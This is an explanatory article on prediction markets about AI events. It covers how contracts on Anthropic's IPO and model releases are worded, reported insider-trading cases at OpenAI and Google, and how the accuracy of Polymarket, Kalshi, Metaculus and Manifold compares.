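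The announcement came a month too late for the October contract. If the same contract had lasted until the end of the year, traders could have argued for either outcome. A strict reader would call this a delay, because Anthropic can't interrupt a training run that hasn't begun. But newspapers could fairly write that Anthropic had paused its next model, and a contract based on credible reporting might then have resolved to Yes. The chip buyer's question has a clearer answer, because a company that postpones one training run by two months and continues its other research still needs its computers.

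### When a listing counts

Markets on initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public, look simpler because a stock either trades or it doesn't. Even so, similar contracts count different things. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and aimed to list on the Nasdaq exchange in mid-November. Polymarket's ladder "Anthropic IPO by __?" had a volume of $6.5 million by early November, with these prices:

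| Deadline | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| November 18 | 9% |
| November 19 | 23% |
| November 20 | 42% |
| November 25 | 57% |
| November 30 | 63% |
| December 15 | 68% |
| December 31 | 68% |

Traders saw a 33% chance that Anthropic would list on November 19 or 20, and only a 5% chance that it would list in December. If it did not list by the end of November, they expected it to wait until the next year.

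Some of the percentages on that page were less reliable than they looked. The page showed 49% for November 24, but a Yes share cost 60 cents and a No share cost 63. Offering to sell No at 63 cents is equivalent to offering to buy Yes at 37, so the 49% was only the midpoint between a 37-cent bid and a 60-cent ask. The gap between bid and ask on the December 31 contract was less than three cents.

Kalshi's contracts count an IPO announcement, not the IPO itself, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026). The article appeared within a day of Anthropic's filing and still reported the chance of an announcement before November 1 as near zero. Either the price was stale or traders didn't think a public prospectus counted as an announcement.

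A third type of contract asks in which month the IPO occurs. Orrery's *The market moved* showed October at 62% in August, with a total volume of $117. October ended without a listing. A 62% forecast should fail more than a third of the time, so the miss is not surprising, but the price reflected very little trading.

Valuation markets also need to define which value counts. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 66% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The title doesn't specify whether this is the value at the offering price or at the close of trading. If Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.6 trillion and they rose 20% on the first day, it would close at $1.92 trillion, in the next bracket up. In April, Struct listed a contract on OpenAI's IPO that uses the closing market value.

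### Trading on secrets

AI lab employees know their lab's release dates before anyone else, and at least one has bet on such knowledge. OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. *Wired* broke the story, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* excerpts. OpenAI confirmed its policy against such trades but named neither the employee nor the bets. This is the best-established case involving an AI lab, though the public knows only the company's conclusion.

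The other cases are only suspected, and the strength of the evidence varies. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets on OpenAI-related markets since March 2023, based on account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. They bet almost $24,000 each on average, which is a lot for newcomers to stake on a product launch.

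The cluster is hard to explain as luck. But Unusual Whales reported on new wallets that won, and the figure would mean more alongside a count of new wallets that made similar bets on other launches and lost. The 13 wallets could also belong to one person, or to people who had all seen the same leak. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, another flagged wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never bet again. The bet looks suspicious, but newspapers were already reporting talks about his return.

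In December 2025, several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. This is weaker evidence than the browser trades, because the sums are small and many people guess at release dates.

The market on Claude Fable 5's return offers even weaker evidence of insider trading. The model had become unavailable to US users in June 2026, and on June 16 traders gave it a 61% chance of coming back by June 22, according to The Monexus' *When the model stops* (2026). The odds of a return had jumped from 15% to 60% about a week before the model came back. Nobody has linked the jump to an insider. Somebody at Anthropic or in government may have traded on advance knowledge, but a public hint or a well-sourced rumor would have had the same effect.

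### The Google engineer

The most detailed allegations concern Google's search data, not its AI models. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner, then traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". Between mid-October and early December 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. One bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year.

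Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges on September 2. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), the motion doesn't flatly deny that he used internal information. His lawyers argue that the bets were not swaps, the type of financial contract that US commodities law covers, and that treating them as swaps would turn a charity raffle into a financial instrument. They also argue that the US has no authority over a foreigner who bets on a foreign platform, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google.

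The jurisdictional argument looks like the most serious one for this defendant, since Polymarket's international exchange is run by a Panama-based entity and officially bars Americans. Lawyers at Akin, writing in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, also expect the case to help clarify how far US commodities law reaches abroad. The claim about commercial value is harder to accept, since other people had bet money on the data.

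The motion still appears to be pending. A court may answer the question about swaps sooner in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier who took part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had urged the judge to let the case proceed. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that he is now due to stand trial in New York with the swaps question still unresolved. Because he is an American soldier, he can't easily use Spagnuolo's argument about foreigners.

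### Are insiders good for the price?

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, used to defend informed trading openly. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". His reasoning is sound up to a point. An engineer who knows that a model will launch on Thursday can buy Yes until the price is close to a dollar, and anyone who sees the price learns when the model will probably launch without having to trade.

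The engineer's profit comes from whoever sold the shares. Traders who expect to trade against insiders protect themselves by offering worse prices or staying away, which makes the market less informative in weeks when no insider is active. The employer loses too, since it paid for the information and had a reason to keep it secret. An employee with a large bet may try to influence the event, for example by delaying a launch for two days.

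The benefit to the public seems small for product launches. Learning about a browser 40 hours early helps almost nobody except the people betting on it. Early news of Fable 5's return would have been more useful, because businesses that relied on the model had to decide whether to switch to another. But a business that saw the price jump to 60% couldn't tell whether an insider or a rumor had moved it.

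Polymarket has since changed its position, and its new rules ban trading on confidential information on both of its exchanges, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms*. The ban will be harder to enforce on the international exchange, where a new wallet isn't linked to a name.

The price of the AGI contract probably reflects little inside information, even though Brockman or Altman could settle it with a single statement. The contract had $9,100 of open orders in May, so someone who knew the date of a declaration could have won at most a few thousand dollars from the open offers, and would have risked a job at OpenAI.

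## How accurate the prices are, and the comparison with Metaculus and Manifold

Suppose Ann and Ben each put a price on the same ten events, and two of the events happen. Ann gives every event 20%. Ben gives the two that happen 70% and 40%, and gives the other eight 10% each.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share called correctly | 80% | 90% |
| Recall | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.053 |

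A call is correct if the price was on the right side of 50%. Among the events that happened, recall is the share that had a price of at least 50%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each price and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Calibration measures how closely prices match how often events happen. Suppose Ann prices ten events at 20% each and two of them happen. Her calibration is perfect and 80% of her calls are correct, but her prices don't help predict which two events will happen.

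### The 90% figure

In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they settled. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) put the figure at 94% four hours before the event. But according to Fan and colleagues, 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets ended in No, so someone who knew nothing about the events could have called 74% of those markets correctly by pricing every one at one cent.

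Take 100 typical markets, of which 26 end in Yes. An accuracy of 90.4% leaves 9.6 mistakes. If every mistake was an event that traders failed to see coming, they caught 16.4 of the 26, a recall of 63%. If every mistake was a false alarm, recall was 100%. The headline figure fits either case. (The 74% covers markets settled up to September 2026, so the mix behind the 2025 figure may have been somewhat different.)

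Brier scores have a similar problem, because a low score is easier to get when questions are nearly settled, as many are a day before they close. The day before a leaderboard market's deadline, for example, traders can usually see the likely winner on the leaderboard. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a score of 0.025 for prices 24 hours ahead, across 7,661 markets. That is a large improvement on the score of about 0.19 from giving every market a 26% chance, if 26% of them ended in Yes.

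### Events the prices missed

To measure recall, Fan and colleagues collected 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened, such as strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic talks. They dated each by the first web report that met the market's rules, then looked up the earlier price of the most heavily traded contract that the event settled as Yes. One day ahead, 193 of the events had a contract trading, and 109 of those (56%) were priced at 50% or higher. A week ahead, the share was 43%. For 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, the shares were 100% a day ahead and 98% a week ahead.

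A day before the news, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. Markets with heavier trading didn't give detectably earlier warnings.

A recall of 56% doesn't prove that the prices were wrong. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, 30 cents is the right price, but three times in ten the event will happen and count as a miss. Some strikes may also be hard to foresee. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low price as assurance that a strike won't happen.

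Neither of the study's two groups closely matches AI model releases, which fall somewhere between a strike and a rate decision. The lab has a date in mind, as a central bank does, but usually doesn't publish it.

Fan and colleagues also measured how much information prices gave about whether an event would happen and, separately, about when. They treated each deadline ladder as a single forecast of the event's date and scored the two parts in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Prices added 0.25 bits a day about whether the event would happen, compared with the base rate for similar ladders. They added only 0.04 bits a day about when it would happen, compared with spreading the same overall chance evenly over the remaining days. About one eighth of the information concerned timing, and even that is uncertain because the margin of error on the timing part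 includes zero. One day before the events, the dates implied by the ladders were typically 18 days too late.

In the ladder for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, traders in April 2026 gave the model an 87% chance of release by April 23 and a 96.9% chance by June 30. Dividing 0.87 by 0.969 gives about a 90% chance of release by April 23, assuming the model came out by June 30. Of the 13% chance that it would miss April 23, 9.9 points were for a release by June 30 and 3.1 were for no release by then.

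That calculation assumes that both prices are from the same day. Prices can move quickly in a launch week, and an older June price of, say, 90% would have changed the answer to 97%.

### When 70 cents doesn't mean 70%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The method fits a line between the log odds implied by prices and the log odds of what happened:

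logit(actual chance) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

If a is 0 and b is 1, the prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply and long shots win less often.

On Kalshi, for trades made between a week and a month before a market closed, b was 1.83 in politics and 1.09 in cryptocurrency. With a at zero, a 70-cent price then means about an 83% chance in politics and 72% in cryptocurrency. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, b rose from 0.99 for trades in the last hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month before closing. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. On Polymarket, the effect of trade size was not robust, but the political bias also appeared, with an average b of 1.45 in politics, against 1.06 for both sports and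 cryptocurrency.

These corrections are rough, because Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise. Neither Le nor Fan and colleagues studied AI markets. Technology launches fall into an "Other" group that makes up 42.5% of Polymarket's markets, and the comparison between the exchanges covers only sports, cryptocurrency and politics. A reader who sees Google at 70% therefore has no tested way to correct the price.

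### Best-model prices and results

*Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (DeFi Rate, 2026) lists the monthly winners from August 2025 to October 2026, which lets readers check a few AI prices directly. Google won every month through January 2026, Anthropic won from February through September, and Google won again in October.

| Date of price | Exchange | Price | Winner | Brier score |
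|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Kalshi | Google, at most about 31% | Google | At least 0.48 |
| Mid-June 2026 | Polymarket | Anthropic, almost certain | Anthropic | Close to 0 |
| October 13, 2026 | Polymarket | Google, 70% | Google | 0.09 |

The August price is the average that Foster McCoy paid when he bet against GPT-5, so it reflects the point when traders were most confused. Google's 83% in January 2025 is too early for the list. For November 2026, Polymarket had Google at 97.25% and Anthropic at 1.45% with six days to go. That Google price scores 0.0008 if Google wins and 0.95 if it doesn't, so one upset would add as much to the total score as about 1,250 successes.

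The winner changed only twice in the 15 months, so always betting on the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14. October 2026 is the most interesting case because traders favored the correct winner when that rule failed. 吳 reported the 70% price 18 days before the deadline, when Anthropic had won eight months in a row. The traders' forecast is less impressive if Google was already leading the table by then, since they could have seen that by checking it.

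Three scored prices are too few to establish whether the market is calibrated. If the true win rate of favorites priced at 70% were only 60%, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take about 84 independent markets at that price, or seven years of monthly markets.

The lead on Arena also changes too quickly for early prices in a year-end market to be very useful as forecasts. In early September 2026, Anthropic had the top three models. By November 24, Google had the top three, and its Gemini 4 Carbon (High) was the favorite in Kalshi's market for the end of December.

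That Kalshi price covers one model, while Polymarket's covers any eligible model the company owns. Adding up Kalshi's prices for Claude models doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because the winner may be a Claude model that Kalshi never listed. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed lost.

### How Metaculus and Manifold work

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people enter probabilities instead of buying shares. They earn points for how accurate their forecasts are over the life of a question, so they benefit from updating when the news changes. The site combines the forecasts into a community prediction that gives recent ones more weight, and nobody can buy extra influence over it.

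On Manifold, people trade shares as they do on Polymarket, but with a play currency called mana. An automated formula sets the price, and a user who spends a lot of mana can move it. Users also write the questions and the rules, so Manifold covers a huge range of topics and has many markets that hardly anybody trades. The analysis in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* excluded markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of the total.

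Polymarket traders bet real money, so they have a reason to act quickly. A trader who spots an outdated price can profit from it within minutes, while a Metaculus forecaster who waits a day to update loses only a few points. Metaculus has an advantage on distant questions, such as those about 2035, because forecasting there ties up no money. In Polymarket's AGI contract, the interest traders give up by holding a position distorts the price.

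### Comparisons on the same questions

A fair comparison needs the same questions, the same rules and forecasts from the same time. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* comes close. It compares the two sites on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, scoring both over the period when both versions were open. The average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. A forecaster would get those average scores by always putting 71% and 67%, respectively, on the right answer.

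The author disclosed working for Metaculus, but the selection of questions is a bigger problem. The bot's operator chose them by personal preference, and many concerned the war in Ukraine. All came from Metaculus, where they typically had far more forecasters. The result is decent evidence that Metaculus did better on this set, but it doesn't show whether the scoring system, the users or the size of the crowd was responsible.

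*Calibration City*, a site by the pseudonymous programmer wasabipesto, provides the broadest matched comparison. It and its successor, Brier.fyi, collect markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. By 2025, wasabipesto had matched 931 markets to equivalent markets on other sites and scored them with a method that rewards early accuracy. Kalshi led by a few percent, Metaculus did best on science, and Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports. One month before closing, 62% of markets were within 30 percentage points of the right answer.

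Money seems to improve forecasts when there is a lot of it. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the 2024 US elections on the same contests and days. In the presidential race, Polymarket, Kalshi and two other betting sources scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This gap is limited evidence of better forecasting because a national race has only one outcome. A forecaster who gave Trump 58% every day would score about 0.18, and one who gave him 50% would score 0.25, regardless of which had judged the chances better.

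The thinly traded markets did worse. In 24 contracts on House districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than a coin toss, while FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.192. Polymarket's AGI contract is also thinly traded.

An analysis in Asterisk (2026) found a statistically significant link between more trading and better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. The millions of dollars traded in a monthly AI market are therefore weak evidence that its price is accurate. The author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, also wanted to compare Polymarket and Kalshi with Metaculus and Manifold, but found too few questions in common.

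A student planned to compare the accuracy of Polymarket and Manifold for an undergraduate thesis, using prices from at least 150 pairs of markets with identical rules, taken one week before they settled. The student also opened a market on the result (Manifold, 2025). In February 2026, it was still open, with a 44% chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate.

### Why averages mislead

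Some comparisons are made without the matching. *Political Leanings in Web3 Betting* (Chen, El Saddik and colleagues, 2024) calculated an average score of 0.74 for Polymarket's political markets and compared it with 0.645 for Metaculus. The score is log₂(P) + 1, where P is the probability given to the actual outcome, so 1 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0. The averages correspond to giving the actual outcome probabilities of about 84% and 78%.

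But the two sites' scores come from different questions. A forecaster who always knew the true chances would average 0.71 on questions where the likelier answer has a 95% chance, and 0.28 on questions where it has an 80% chance. That difference, which comes entirely from the questions, is much larger than the one between Polymarket and Metaculus.

Metaculus's own scores vary just as much. Its Brier score was 0.084 on the 64 questions copied to Manifold, but a Metaculus review of its record put the score on yes-or-no AI questions at 0.207, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Hypermind (2026), which runs play-money markets, reported that it was about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, but that comparison also used the same method on different questions.

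There appears to be no published comparison of Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold on matched AI questions. Ryan Kidd, who helped fund Calibration City, asked for a tracker of AI forecasts, and wasabipesto agreed that it was important. Both also noted that the AI questions people care about most take years to settle, and that a good record on short questions may not carry over to these longer ones.

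### Three different AGI questions

The sites' AGI forecasts are hard to compare because the questions differ. Polymarket's contract depends on whether OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026, and traders put the chance at 12% in early June. On Metaculus's best-known AGI question, forecasters predict a date. Its rules require a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach set scores on tests of knowledge and programming. Traders in a popular Manifold market bet on the year an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, which includes no physical assembly task.

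Any lab could settle the Metaculus or Manifold question, but Polymarket's can resolve Yes only if OpenAI declares AGI. If OpenAI did so with a system that couldn't assemble the car, Polymarket's Yes shares would pay out while the Metaculus question stayed open. A rival's system that passed every test would settle the Metaculus question without resolving Polymarket's.
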